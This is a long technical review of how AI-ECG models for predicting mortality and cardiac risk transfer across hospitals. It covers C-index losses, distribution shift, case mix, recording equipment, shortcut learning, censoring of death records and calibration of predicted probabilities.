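| C-index for cardiovascular death | Stanford | Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| SEER | 0.782 | 0.776 |
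| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.658 | 0.759 |
| Both combined | 0.795 | 0.811 |

SEER performed about equally well at both sites, but its lead over the formula shrank from 0.124 to 0.017 because the formula did much better at Cedars-Sinai. A hospital there would therefore gain little by replacing the formula with SEER. Using both still raised the C-index by about 0.05, though the exact size of this increase is unclear because the Cedars-Sinai group had only 4,065 patients and each of its scores has an uncertainty of at least 0.03.

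SEER performed well at two American hospitals but far worse among British volunteers in UK Biobank. The AIRE group downloaded the model and found a C-index of 0.572 for cardiovascular death (interval 0.514 to 0.630), barely above chance. AIRE's fine-tuned version scored 0.695 on the same task. However, the AIRE group was comparing SEER with its own model, which had the advantage of fine-tuning on primary-care patients.

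### Sudden cardiac death

*Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* (Dockrill, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *Nature* on sudden cardiac death. Researchers trained a network on more than 440,000 Swedish ECGs, then tested it on almost 140,000 patients in the United States and a smaller group in Taiwan.

In the Swedish sample, the network classified 2.2% of patients as high-risk, of whom 7% died suddenly within a year. The usual method, which uses ultrasound to measure how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, flagged 1.9% of patients, of whom 4.6% died suddenly within a year.

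Dockrill gives results for the high-risk group only for Sweden, where the network was built. These results support the network's value there but don't show how much of that value remained in the other two countries.

### When "no significant difference" means little

A model can appear to transfer well only because the external test is too small to detect a loss in performance. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI-ECG to Stratify Long-Term Mortality Risk and Prognosis in TAVR Patients*, studied people who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They trained a network on images of ECGs from before the procedure to predict death within three years. They used data from 460 patients at a Beijing hospital, setting aside 30% of them for the internal test, and tested the model externally on 251 patients from a hospital in Zhejiang province.

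The model's AUROC was 0.767 in the internal test and 0.712 in the external test, which Shi and colleagues call comparable. The difference had a p-value of 0.428, so a difference at least as large would often arise by chance if the model worked equally well in both places. This result doesn't establish that it does.

The confidence intervals show how little the test could rule out. They run from 0.657 to 0.877 for the internal score and from 0.627 to 0.795 for the external one. Dividing the width of each by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 0.056 and 0.043. The standard error of the difference is then

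√(0.056² + 0.043²) ≈ 0.071,

and the 95% interval for the loss is 0.055 ± 1.96 × 0.071, or roughly −0.08 to 0.19. The data are therefore compatible with a model that improves by 0.08 at the second hospital and with one that falls from 0.767 to below 0.6. If the true loss were 0.14, a study of this size would miss it about half the time.

The main problem is the small number of deaths. Only 42 of the 460 Beijing patients died within three years, so the internal test probably included about 13 deaths, compared with 59 in the external group.

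To show that a model transfers, researchers would have to choose the largest loss in performance they could accept, such as 0.05, and show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. Even if Shi and colleagues had found no difference, their interval would have reached 0.14. They would have needed nearly eight times as many patients in each group to lower that limit to 0.05.

The external results also contain an inconsistency. Shi and colleagues classify 39 patients as high-risk, of whom 24 died, and 212 as low-risk, of whom 35 died. The model therefore flagged 24 of the 59 deaths, or 41%, but the paper reports a sensitivity of 69.5% at the same threshold. That figure, and the specificity and predictive values reported with it, would be correct if the model had flagged 99 patients, of whom 41 died, so they probably come from a lower threshold than the one stated. This mistake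 wouldn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

The work on ECG images has the same problem. Sau and colleagues printed and scanned 50 Boston ECGs to imitate a clinic without digital records. The image network had a C-index of 0.782 on the scans, and a network using the original signals had 0.825. They call the performance comparable because the p-value was 0.15, but the interval around 0.782 runs from 0.647 to 0.916.

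### Is it the setting or the model?

*Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, an October 2026 systematic review of 13 studies, reports AUROCs from 0.707 to 0.894 for death within a year or less. It reads this range optimistically, attributing it to differences in setting rather than inconsistent models, because the lowest AUROC comes from surgical patients followed for 30 days and the highest from a general hospital population followed for a year.

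Mortality models can perform differently across health systems even when each is tested where it was trained. Raghunath and colleagues trained a network at Geisinger, an American health system, and it reached an AUROC of 0.88 for death within one year. In *Towards artificial intelligence-based learning health system for population-level mortality prediction using electrocardiograms*, Sun, Kalmady and colleagues (2023) trained a network of the same design on patients in Alberta, Canada, and it reached 0.796. Both models were tested on local patients, so the difference of about 0.08 must come from the patients, the records or the details of training.

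But the review's explanation doesn't account for its lowest score, 0.707. Another team got that score when it tested PreOpNet, a model that predicts death within 30 days of a procedure, on high-risk surgical patients in Basel. PreOpNet had scored 0.83 for the same outcome in its developers' own test, and 0.79 and 0.75 at two other institutions. A different follow-up period can't explain these drops. The Basel patients may have been harder to rank because they were all at high risk, but the model may also have worked less well there. The score of ECG-MACE, a Taiwanese model, also dropped from 0.89 to 0.83 at an independent institution, for the same outcome over the same one-year period.

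Lin and colleagues are more pessimistic in their 2025 review, concluding that models predicting long-term outcomes lose 5% to 20% of their AUROC in external tests, while diagnostic models have lost less. They base this estimate on only four studies, two of mortality and two of atrial fibrillation, and the losses in their table range from about 3% to 23%. These percentages make the losses look small because a model no better than chance still scores 0.5. The largest fall, from 0.894 to 0.688, is 23% of the original score but about half of its margin above chance.

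The model that Tsai and colleagues trained at Tri-Service had this largest fall. Lin and colleagues list the following AUROCs for it and for AIRE.

| Test patients | Tsai and colleagues' model | AIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Home hospital | 0.894 (1 year) | 0.831 (5 years) |
| Second Taiwanese hospital | 0.858 (1 year) | – |
| SaMi-Trop | 0.695 (2 years) | 0.777 (2 years) |
| CODE-15% | 0.688 (5 years) | 0.803 (5 years) |
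| ELSA-Brasil | – | 0.731 (5 years) |
| UK Biobank | – | 0.654 (5 years) |

The longer prediction horizons in Brazil probably explain little of the Taiwanese model's drop in performance. In Alberta, the ECG-only network of Sun and colleagues scored only slightly lower for death within five years (0.798) than for death within one year (0.812).

SaMi-Trop provides the most direct test of the systematic review's claim, because AIRE and Tsai and colleagues' model both ranked the same 1,959 patients there over the same two years. AIRE scored 0.08 higher, even though it had the lower score when each model was tested in its own health system, so the setting can't be the only reason scores vary. The difference is larger on CODE-15% but less informative, because AIRE's score there probably comes from the version fine-tuned on CODE patients. The systematic review's main results table leaves out both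 Brazilian scores for Tsai and colleagues' model, 0.695 and 0.688, which makes the model look much more stable than it was.

AIRE's loss in performance on external data ranged from very small in CODE-15% to severe in UK Biobank, where its specificity also fell from 76% to 33%. A single percentage for external loss hides this variation, and a hospital can't use it to predict how a particular model will perform on its own patients.

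The systematic review also treats a study from Brazilian primary care as evidence that the prognostic signal in ECGs generalises beyond rich countries. That study trained and tested its model within the same Brazilian network. It shows that ECGs contain information about mortality in Brazil, but a model trained elsewhere might still predict mortality poorly there.

Six of the 13 studies had no external test. They include two of the largest, by Raghunath and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, both of which the review rates as having a low risk of bias. That rating concerns how well a study was designed and analysed, so a hospital outside Geisinger or Alberta would still have to test the models on its own patients.

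## Why does the ranking get worse at a new site?

A model can be just as accurate at a new hospital and still have a lower C-index, because the patients there may be harder to rank, even for a perfect model. The recordings and death records can also differ between sites.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Let x be a patient's ECG, and let y be 1 if the patient dies within five years and 0 otherwise. Each site has a joint distribution P(x, y), which can be factored as P(x)·P(y | x) or as P(y)·P(x | y). Statisticians name the kinds of distribution shift after the factor that changes.

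Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a hospital may see more atrial fibrillation than a clinic, but patients with identical tracings have the same risk of death in both places.

In prevalence shift, the proportion of patients who die, P(y), changes, but the distribution of ECGs among those who die and among those who survive, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a heart clinic starts to accept more late referrals, so more of its patients die. This is prevalence shift if the ECGs of patients who die look like those of patients who died before, and the survivors' ECGs also look the same as before.

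In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. For example, a patient whose ECG shows a blocked coronary artery is less likely to die in a city hospital that can reopen the artery within an hour than in a town several hours from such a hospital.

Prevalence shift alone can't damage the ranking. By Bayes' rule, the odds of death for a given ECG are

P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)] · [P(y=1) / P(y=0)].

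A change in prevalence multiplies every patient's odds of death by the same number, so their order doesn't change. AUROC at five years also stays the same, because it compares a random patient who died with a random survivor. The C-index can change a little, because it also compares patients who both died. This fits the finding that death rates alone don't explain how well Lukyanenko and colleagues' networks transferred.

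Pure prevalence shift is probably rare. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guide to reporting multicentre studies, notes that centres with very different outcome rates may also differ in case mix, because characteristics outside the model help determine who has the outcome.

Covariate shift can make a network perform worse because real networks predict better on some ECGs than on others. It would not harm the predictions of a model that had learned P(y | x) exactly for every possible ECG. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes a European test of a network that detects a weakly pumping left ventricle. The network did well overall but worse in patients with a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex. Its average score would be lower at a hospital with more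 such patients, even if it worked as well as before within each group.

### How a correct model can get a lower C-index

Suppose a model knows every patient's hazard exactly, hazards are proportional and nobody is censored. The probability that patient 1 dies before patient 2 is then patient 1's share of their combined hazard:

exp(φ₁) / (exp(φ₁) + exp(φ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(φ₁ − φ₂))),

where φ is the logarithm of a patient's relative risk, or log-risk. The model ranks the pair correctly if the patient with the higher φ dies first. Writing D for the difference φ₁ − φ₂, this happens with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−|D|)). The C-index is the average of this probability over all pairs:

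C = E[1 / (1 + exp(−|D|))].

If D is 0, the model is right half the time. If D is 1, so that one patient has 2.7 times the other's hazard, it is right 73% of the time, and if D is 3, 95% of the time. If the log-risks follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then D follows one with standard deviation σ√2, and numerical integration gives these values:

| Standard deviation of log-risk | C-index of a perfect model |
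|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.631 |
| 1.0 | 0.725 |
| 1.5 | 0.787 |
| 2.0 | 0.828 |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 lowers the C-index by 0.094, even though every prediction is exactly right. Retraining on the same inputs wouldn't help, because patients with similar risks die in a nearly random order. For comparison, xECG's C-index fell by 0.107 between Brazil and Boston.

Under these assumptions, the local ECG-only networks' scores of 0.80 in Brazil and 0.77 in Boston correspond to standard deviations of about 1.65 and 1.35. The real data don't meet the assumptions, so these numbers only illustrate that a small difference in spread can change the score by 0.03.

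Case mix can also raise a score. *Predicting risk of cardiovascular events 1 to 3 years post‐myocardial infarction* describes a risk index for heart attack survivors. In a registry of 4,672 Australian patients, the index scored 0.849 for predicting death, somewhat higher than among the patients used to build it. The Australian patients had more varied risk factors, which makes ranking easier. But age and heart failure were also more strongly linked to bad outcomes among them, so case mix was not the only difference.

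### Separating case mix from a wrong model

*External validity of risk models* (Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg, 2010) proposed benchmark values that help separate the two explanations. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) explains how to calculate them for yes-or-no outcomes, where the C-index equals AUROC.

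The model-based C-index is the score the model would get at the new site if its predictions were correct there. Researchers estimate it by simulating each new patient's outcome with the predicted probability and scoring the model on the simulated outcomes, repeating the simulation at least 100 times. If it is lower than the original score, the new patients are harder to rank. The refitted C-index is the score after re-estimating the model's coefficients on the new patients. If it is higher than the observed score, the imported coefficients are wrong for that site.

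Nieboer and colleagues tested this in a simulation with one predictor. When they reduced the predictor's standard deviation by a quarter and kept its effect the same, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The model-based value was also 0.88 to 0.89, correctly indicating that the fall came from case mix. When they instead raised the standard deviation by half and weakened the effect by a third, the score stayed at 0.92, but the model-based value was 0.96, which revealed the weaker effect. A model's score can therefore stay the same at a new site because two changes cancel out. A permutation test based only on the change in score detected a difference between these populations in at most 3% of the simulated samples.

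The method also works on real patients. Nieboer and colleagues took a model that uses age, movement and pupil reactions to predict death within six months of a brain injury. The model scored 0.71 on the trial used to build it and between 0.64 and 0.85 on 14 others. The table shows three of those 14.

| Study | Observed score | Model-based value | Refitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
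| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The scores in SLIN and SAP are almost the same but have different causes. The SLIN patients were more alike in risk, and no choice of coefficients would have ranked them better. The SAP patients were more varied and should have been easier to rank, but the wrong coefficients lowered the score by about 0.05. In APOE, the predictors were much more closely related to death than the model assumed.

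Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, recommend measuring how much the patients in two datasets differ before interpreting a prediction model's score on the external one. They train a separate "membership model" to predict which dataset a patient comes from, using the predictors and the outcome. If it does little better than chance, the external test only shows that the result is reproducible in similar patients, not that the prediction model transfers to different ones. Their example used models for detecting blood clots in the leg. The membership model scored 0.56, close to chance, for one external dataset and 0.71 and 0.68 for two others, so only the last two were much of a test of transfer.

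Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues developed a model-based C-index for survival data that is robust to censoring (*A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*). *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* notes that this index resembles an earlier measure for proportional hazards models, which averages 1/(1 + exp(−|D|)) over all pairs, as in the formula above. Researchers can compute that average from the risk scores alone, without knowing who died. But if a network's scores were too extreme, the patients' risks would look more varied than they are. A calibrated version therefore first adjusts the predictions to the outcomes at the new site.

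Another approach is to reweight the patients in a test dataset so that they resemble a chosen target population, as de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues do in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*. If a model's scores at two sites still differ after reweighting, the measured differences in case mix aren't the reason. In their simulations, the result was unbiased only if the weighting model allowed for non-linear effects and the test data included every kind of patient in the target population. Brazilian primary care and a Boston intensive care unit would probably not meet the second condition. *Model-Based ROC Curve* extends the benchmark idea to the whole ROC curve by comparing the observed curve with the one expected if the predicted risks were correct.

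A neural network has millions of weights, so the nearest thing to refitting it is training a new network locally. Comparing the imported network with a local one is therefore a version of the refitted comparison. In Boston, xECG scored about 0.06 below the local model, out of a total drop of 0.107. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* supports using a local model as the standard. In its simulations, no imported model beat the one built on the test population itself. In one population, the local model scored 0.663 and the five imported models scored between 0.556 and 0.663. With networks, this holds only if the local site has enough deaths to train on.

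### From the clinic to the ward

Age and sex did not fully explain the differences between sites, so Lukyanenko and colleagues suspect that the care setting contributes, but they did not test this.

The ranking may get worse at a new site partly because hospitals select patients by illness. Many people who have an ECG in primary care are well, so an abnormal tracing helps to separate the ill from the healthy. On a ward, nearly everyone is ill, and a patient with a normal ECG may have cancer or a severe infection, which can be as dangerous as heart disease. An abnormal ECG is therefore a weaker sign of who will die first.

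Some ECG findings also have different causes in the two settings. A fast heart rate in an emergency department may come from pain or fever and pass within hours, whereas in a clinic patient at rest it is more likely to reflect a lasting illness. Treatment also changes the risk that a tracing indicates. When an ECG shows a large heart attack, doctors act at once, and the patient's risk afterwards depends on how well the treatment works.

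The deaths differ in how predictable they are. Hospital patients who die tend to do so soon after the ECG, whereas a death four years after a clinic visit may come from a cancer or an accident that no ECG could have predicted.

Age gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Among adults, the death rate doubles about every eight years of age, so each year adds about 0.087 to the log-risk. In CODE-15%, age has a standard deviation of 19.8 years, which gives a standard deviation of log-risk of 1.7 and a C-index of about 0.81, close to the 0.79 that age and sex actually scored. In MIMIC-IV-ECG, from Boston, the standard deviation of age is 17.1 years, which should give a C-index of about 0.79, but age and sex scored 0.66. The narrower range of ages therefore explains only about 0.02 of the 0.13 difference between the two sites. A score of 0.66 would require each year of age to add less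 than half as much to the log-risk in MIMIC-IV-ECG as in the general population. This weaker relationship between age and death is a concept shift, most likely caused by the selection of patients by illness.

Researchers could test the care-setting explanation within MIMIC-IV-ECG by training one network on outpatient recordings and another on inpatient recordings, then testing both on both groups. The hospital and its death records would stay the same, so a large drop in ranking performance from one group to the other would point to the setting. The result would be less clear if wards and clinics used different ECG machines.

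### Machines, filters and sampling rates

An ECG file also depends on the equipment that recorded it. If Lukyanenko and colleagues had not converted the Boston files from 500 to 400 measurements per second, every heartbeat would have appeared 25% longer to a network trained on CODE-15%. A heart rate of 75 beats per minute would have looked like 60, and a normal QRS complex of 100 milliseconds would have looked like 125, which doctors would call wide.

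Filters are harder to undo. ECG machines filter out slow drift and fast noise, but strong filtering can also distort the signal just after the QRS complex or round off the complex's peak. Lukyanenko and colleagues examined what their networks respond to and found that high-risk patients tended to have smaller QRS complexes. A filter that lowers the peaks could therefore raise the predicted risk.

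A change in equipment that raises every patient's score by the same amount has no effect on the C-index. The ranking gets worse only if the change affects some patients more than others. This can happen if a hospital uses several kinds of machine, or if a filter distorts narrow peaks more than wide ones. Equipment can therefore make predicted probabilities wrong while the ranking stays much the same.

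*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) studied networks that classify heartbeats. Its model had a micro-F1 score, a measure of correct classification, of 0.90 to 0.98 when the training and test data came from the same collection. It did much worse on other collections, and its scores there depended strongly on which collection it was trained on. Two other kinds of model showed the same asymmetry, which the study attributes to dataset factors such as the sampling rate and the choice of leads. The shared pattern suggests that the data are responsible rather than the design of one model. It can't show which difference between the datasets matters, because their patients differ too.

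### When only one lead is available

Handheld recorders and smartwatches usually record only lead I, the voltage between the two arms. Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, tested whether models built for twelve leads still work on such recordings. They fine-tuned seven published models on twelve-lead ECGs, then tested them without retraining on recordings with all but one lead removed. Across 24 classification tasks, including mortality in MIMIC-IV-ECG, the average AUROC fell by 0.145 to 0.349 when only lead I was kept.

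The table shows the three models that are also in BenchECG, together with RELAY, the researchers' own model.

| Model | AUROC, twelve leads | AUROC, lead I only | Loss with lead I | Loss with lead II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 0.892 | 0.747 | 0.145 | 0.136 |
| ECGFounder | 0.890 | 0.663 | 0.227 | 0.226 |
| ST-MEM | 0.876 | 0.527 | 0.349 | 0.155 |
| RELAY | 0.880 | 0.759 | 0.121 | 0.103 |

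The models' scores with twelve leads are nearly the same and don't predict how the models will perform with one lead. ST-MEM fell almost to chance with lead I but not with lead II, which records the heart's electrical activity from a different angle.

A single lead contains less information, but that explains only part of the loss. Most models need twelve inputs, so developers fill the missing leads with zeros, and these flat lines are unlike anything in the training data. RELAY leaves missing leads out and was pretrained on random selections of leads. In a controlled comparison on six rhythm and conduction diagnoses, filling missing leads with zeros in both pretraining and testing lowered RELAY's AUROC by 0.056 to 0.064. Using zeros in pretraining but leaving the missing leads out in testing lowered it by only 0.005 to 0.012, so most of the harm came from the zeros in the test recordings.

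Models can also do much better if their developers know in advance which leads the models will get. Coppola and colleagues mention a 2021 competition in which entrants trained models for smaller sets of leads. Scores with two leads were within 2% of scores with twelve. But the competition covered only conditions that doctors diagnose from the ECG itself, and mortality may depend more on the missing leads.

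Results varied even more on real devices, which add noise and use different electrode positions. The seven models' average AUROC for recognising normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation on a handheld recorder ranged from 0.413 to 0.808, compared with 0.876 for RELAY. On recordings from an adhesive patch, whose lead matches none of the standard twelve, ST-MEM's score ranged from 0.500 to 0.820 depending on which of its twelve inputs received the signal.

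Networks trained in Boston may do badly on CODE-15% partly because its files contain zeros at both ends. Experiments with RELAY make this more plausible. When zeros replaced missing leads, a version pretrained only on complete recordings lost 0.076 to 0.099, while a version that had already learned from zeros lost 0.044 to 0.058. This evidence is indirect, because the zeros in CODE-15% stand for missing seconds. Missing leads can't explain the drop between Brazil and Boston, since both datasets have all twelve.

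### Can a network use the machine as a shortcut?

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome at the source site only because of how the data were produced there. Suppose a hospital uses one make of ECG machine in intensive care and another in its clinics. A network could learn to recognise the intensive-care machine and predict a high risk for patients recorded on it. This would improve the ranking at that hospital but could make it worse at another, where the same machine might be used in a clinic.

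Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, tested pretrained models for shortcuts of this kind. They used 8,888 ECGs from two devices at one site in PTB-XL, a German dataset. Normal ECGs made up 82% of the recordings from one device but only 29% from the other. A simple classifier using ECGFounder's features could identify the recording device with an AUROC of 0.96, even among patients with the same diagnosis.

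The features therefore contain information about the device, but a diagnostic model built on them might not use it. To test this, the researchers trained two final layers to separate normal from abnormal ECGs, one on unweighted data and the other on recordings weighted so that device and diagnosis were unrelated. They then reweighted the same test recordings to reverse the original link between device and diagnosis. The layer trained on unweighted data lost 0.023 more AUROC than the other, so it had used the device-related signal. With CLEF-Small, a single-lead model, the extra loss was 0.060.

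CLEF-Small relied more on the device than ECGFounder did, although a classifier was worse at identifying the device from CLEF-Small's features (0.90 against 0.96). How well a classifier can identify the device is therefore a poor guide to whether a prediction depends on it. Mussabayeva and colleagues also compared sites within PTB-XL and found that the model with almost no information about the site transferred worst. For another pair of devices, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated, the test showed no reliance on the device.

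These results don't isolate the effect of the hardware, because staff also used the two devices at different times and on different kinds of patients. A model that knew only age, sex and the year of recording showed an extra loss of 0.061, which was larger than ECGFounder's. A model that appears to detect the device may therefore partly be detecting the kind of patient recorded on it.

The extra loss of 0.023 is also small compared with the 0.134 that ECGFounder's mortality score lost between Brazil and Boston, though the tasks and measures differ. The study shows that shortcuts exist in ECG models, but it covers diagnosis, not mortality prediction. Mortality predictions could be more vulnerable to shortcuts, because where a patient has an ECG is closely related to how ill they are.

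### How each site learns of a death

The test labels can also differ between sites. In MIMIC-IV, deaths come from hospital and state records, and follow-up ends one year after the last hospital visit. Boston Children's uses an internal database. The Brazilian researchers matched their patients to the national death register.

Each method misses some deaths, and a missed death counts as a survivor. If a site missed one death in five, about 2,100 of the 225,000 apparent survivors in CODE-15% would have died. A good network gives these patients high risks, many of which would count as mistakes in the C-index. But these patients are fewer than 1% of the apparent survivors, so the C-index would fall by only about 0.003. In Boston, about 5% of the apparent survivors would have died, and it would fall by about 0.01. Missed deaths are therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop, unless they are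 far more common than this.

The one-year limit in Boston has a different effect. If a patient last visited in January 2012 and died in March 2013, the dataset records no death and their follow-up ends in January 2013. Patients who stay well also drop out after a year, so from the second year onwards the C-index compares deaths mainly with patients who are also ill. These patients probably differ less in risk than the full starting group, so even a correct model would rank them less well. A national register would keep the healthy patients in the comparison.

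Repeated ECGs push the score in the same direction. In MIMIC-IV-ECG, 15.8% of patients died during follow-up, but those patients account for 27.4% of the ECGs. Ignoring censoring, both patients died in about 9% of comparable pairs if researchers use one ECG per patient, and in about 16% if they use every ECG. These pairs are usually harder to rank than pairs in which only one patient died. CODE-15% has survival data for only one ECG per patient, so this affects only the Boston scores.

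Repeated ECGs also affect training. When a network is trained on every Boston recording, a patient with 20 ECGs has 20 times the weight of a patient with one, so the network learns mostly from people who are often in hospital. This may be another reason it ranks primary-care patients poorly.

### Why is five-year mortality in Boston 24.5% or 36%?

Lukyanenko and colleagues report a five-year mortality of 24.5% for the Boston ECGs, while Lunelli and colleagues report 36%. Lunelli and colleagues list all 800,035 recordings, so they don't seem to have selected the sickest patients.

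The most likely reason is how censoring was handled. The 24.5% figure was calculated by counting patients who left the dataset early as survivors, and a Kaplan–Meier estimate would be higher. Lunelli and colleagues don't explain their method, but readers can check this against the published numbers.

In Lukyanenko and colleagues' version of the data, 14.8% of the ECGs were followed by death within one year and 18.4% within two. The recordings without a death had an average follow-up of 3.0 years, with a standard deviation of 2.8. These two values fit a pattern in which a third of these recordings leave the data after exactly one year and the rest leave at a constant rate after that. Under that pattern, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of five-year mortality is 36% to 37%. For CODE-15%, a similar calculation assumes that follow-up times form a bell curve and raises 3.4% to between 4.6% and 4.9%.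 Lunelli and colleagues report 4.7%. The method of counting can therefore explain the whole difference in both datasets. Leaving out everyone with less than five years of follow-up would have given more than 60% in Boston.

Lunelli and colleagues also took the deaths from MIMIC-IV's hospital admissions file, which records deaths during a hospital stay. Using only those deaths would have lowered their figure, so it can't explain why their figure is higher.

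The 24.5% is too low, because some of the patients who left must have died within the five years. The 36% is probably too high, because it is calculated as if those who left died at the same rate as those who kept coming back to the hospital.

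## Are predicted probabilities and alarm thresholds still right at a new site?

A mortality model can rank patients at a new hospital well and still give most of them the wrong probability of death. The C-index can't detect this error because it measures only ranking. Five-year mortality is about 4.7% in CODE-15% and 36% in MIMIC-IV-ECG, so probabilities that are accurate for the Brazilian patients could be far too low for those in Boston.

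### One score, two probabilities

In a Cox model, a patient with risk score φ(x) has the survival probability S(t | x) = S₀(t)^exp(φ(x)). Suppose the average patient at each site has a score of 0 and a risk equal to the site's five-year mortality. The baseline survival S₀(5) is then 0.953 in Brazil and 0.64 in Boston. A patient with twice the average patient's hazard has exp(φ(x)) = 2, so their five-year risk is 1 − 0.953² ≈ 9% with the Brazilian baseline and 1 − 0.64² ≈ 59% with the Boston one.

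| Patient's hazard | Five-year risk, Brazilian baseline | Five-year risk, Boston baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 2.4% | 20% |
| Average | 4.7% | 36% |
| Twice the average | 9.2% | 59% |
| Four times the average | 17.5% | 83% |

If a hospital in Boston used the model with its Brazilian baseline, a doctor would tell a patient with twice the average hazard that the risk is 9%, when the correct figure is 59%. The order of the patients is the same with either baseline, so the C-index is the same too. An alarm set at a 20% risk would sound for everyone above half the average hazard with the correct baseline, but only for patients above 4.6 times the average with the Brazilian one.

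The example treats a site's overall mortality as the risk of its average patient, which is only approximately true. It also assumes that the network gives average patients in Brazil and Boston the same score. In practice, Boston patients should get higher scores because they are older and more often ill, and this would correct part of the error. To correct all of it, the average Boston score would have to correspond to 9.3 times the Brazilian hazard. If the death rate doubles with every eight years of age, the age difference of 13.5 years accounts for a factor of only about 3.2. A network that detected only this age difference would predict a risk of about 14% for the average Boston patient, still far below 36%.

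### Measuring calibration when some patients leave early

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed death rates. The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio. For five-year risks, the expected value is the average prediction, and the observed value is one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate of five-year survival, which allows for patients who leave early:

O/E = (1 − S_KM(5)) / average of (1 − S(5 | xᵢ)).

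A ratio above 1 means that more patients died than the model predicted. If a model predicted an average risk of 4.7% in a population where 36% died, the ratio would be 7.7.

Studies of yes-or-no outcomes often report calibration-in-the-large instead. This is the constant researchers would have to add to every patient's predicted log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), to make the average prediction correct. It is 0 if the average prediction is already correct and negative if it is too high.

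The calibration slope measures whether the differences between patients have the right size. Researchers fit a new Cox regression at the target site with the imported score as its only input:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(b · φ(x)).

The slope b is 1 if the predicted differences in risk between patients are right. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5, a patient whose predicted hazard is four times another's has only twice the hazard. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers estimate the slope with a logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted log-odds.

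A calibration curve shows how a model's errors vary with predicted risk. Researchers can sort patients by predicted risk into, for example, ten groups and plot each group's average prediction against its Kaplan–Meier risk. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. The curve can reveal errors that cancel in the overall average, such as predictions that are too low for healthy patients and too high for ill ones. But it needs many deaths, because each point uses only a fraction of the patients.

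The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a patient who died by time t and 0 for one who was still alive. With censored data, each patient gets a weight:

BS(t) = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · (yᵢ − pᵢ)².

If G(s) is the probability that a patient is still under observation at time s, a patient who died at time s counts 1/G(s) times, and a patient who outlived the horizon t counts 1/G(t) times. Patients who left before t without dying get a weight of 0. With a horizon of four years, patient A from the earlier C-index example, who died after one year, counts once. B left after two years and gets a weight of 0. C and D each count 1.5 times, so the four weights still add up to four. Like Uno's version of the C-index, this weighting assumes that censoring is unrelated to risk, which is doubtful in Boston.

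A lower Brier score is better, but its scale depends on the death rate. Predicting the correct average risk π for every patient gives a score of π(1 − π), which is 0.045 at a mortality of 4.7% and 0.230 at 36%. Brier scores from Brazil and Boston are therefore not comparable unless researchers compare each with the score of this constant prediction. The Brier score also combines ranking and calibration in one number, so it can't replace the slope or the ratio.

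### Wrong from training, or wrong because of the new site?

A model's predicted probabilities can be wrong even at its home site. In *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect a weakly pumping heart, defined as a left ventricle that ejects 40% or less of its blood per beat. They tested it on 4,092 patients from three clinical sites whose data were not used in training. The network's average predicted probability was 28.4%, but only 8.72% of the patients had the condition. Its AUROC was still 0.878.

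The researchers corrected the probabilities with Platt scaling, which replaces each log-odds value z with a + b·z. They estimated a and b on patients from the training sites and applied the same values at the new sites. The average prediction fell to 8.6%. AUROC didn't change, because the correction keeps patients in the same order.

Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, got a different result from the same kind of correction. Their model uses vital signs and laboratory values, not ECGs, to predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital after their first 48 hours in the unit. They trained the model and fitted the Platt scaling on patients from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where the MIMIC-IV-ECG data were collected. They tested it on 54,696 stays in 205 other American hospitals.

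| At the new sites | Heart pumping, raw | Heart pumping, rescaled | Intensive care, raw | Intensive care, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the outcome | 8.72% | 8.72% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Calibration-in-the-large (ideal 0) | −2.01 | 0.02 | – | −0.08 |
| Calibration slope (ideal 1) | 1.06 | 0.99 | – | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.121 | 0.061 | 0.174 | 0.088 |
| Brier score of a constant prediction | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

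Before rescaling, both models ranked patients well but had a worse Brier score than a constant prediction, probably because the developers gave the uncommon outcome extra emphasis in training. Ozek and colleagues' network predicted odds about 7.5 times too high (exp(2.01)), which they attribute to repeating patients with the condition and giving them extra weight. Uddin and colleagues drew deaths and survivors in roughly equal numbers.

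The heart-pumping results don't show how accurate predicted probabilities remain in a substantially different population, because the new sites belonged to the same three health systems as the training sites and the condition was almost equally common in both groups (8.72% and 8.71%). A correction derived from the training sites fixed the error at the new sites, so the error must have been nearly the same in both groups.

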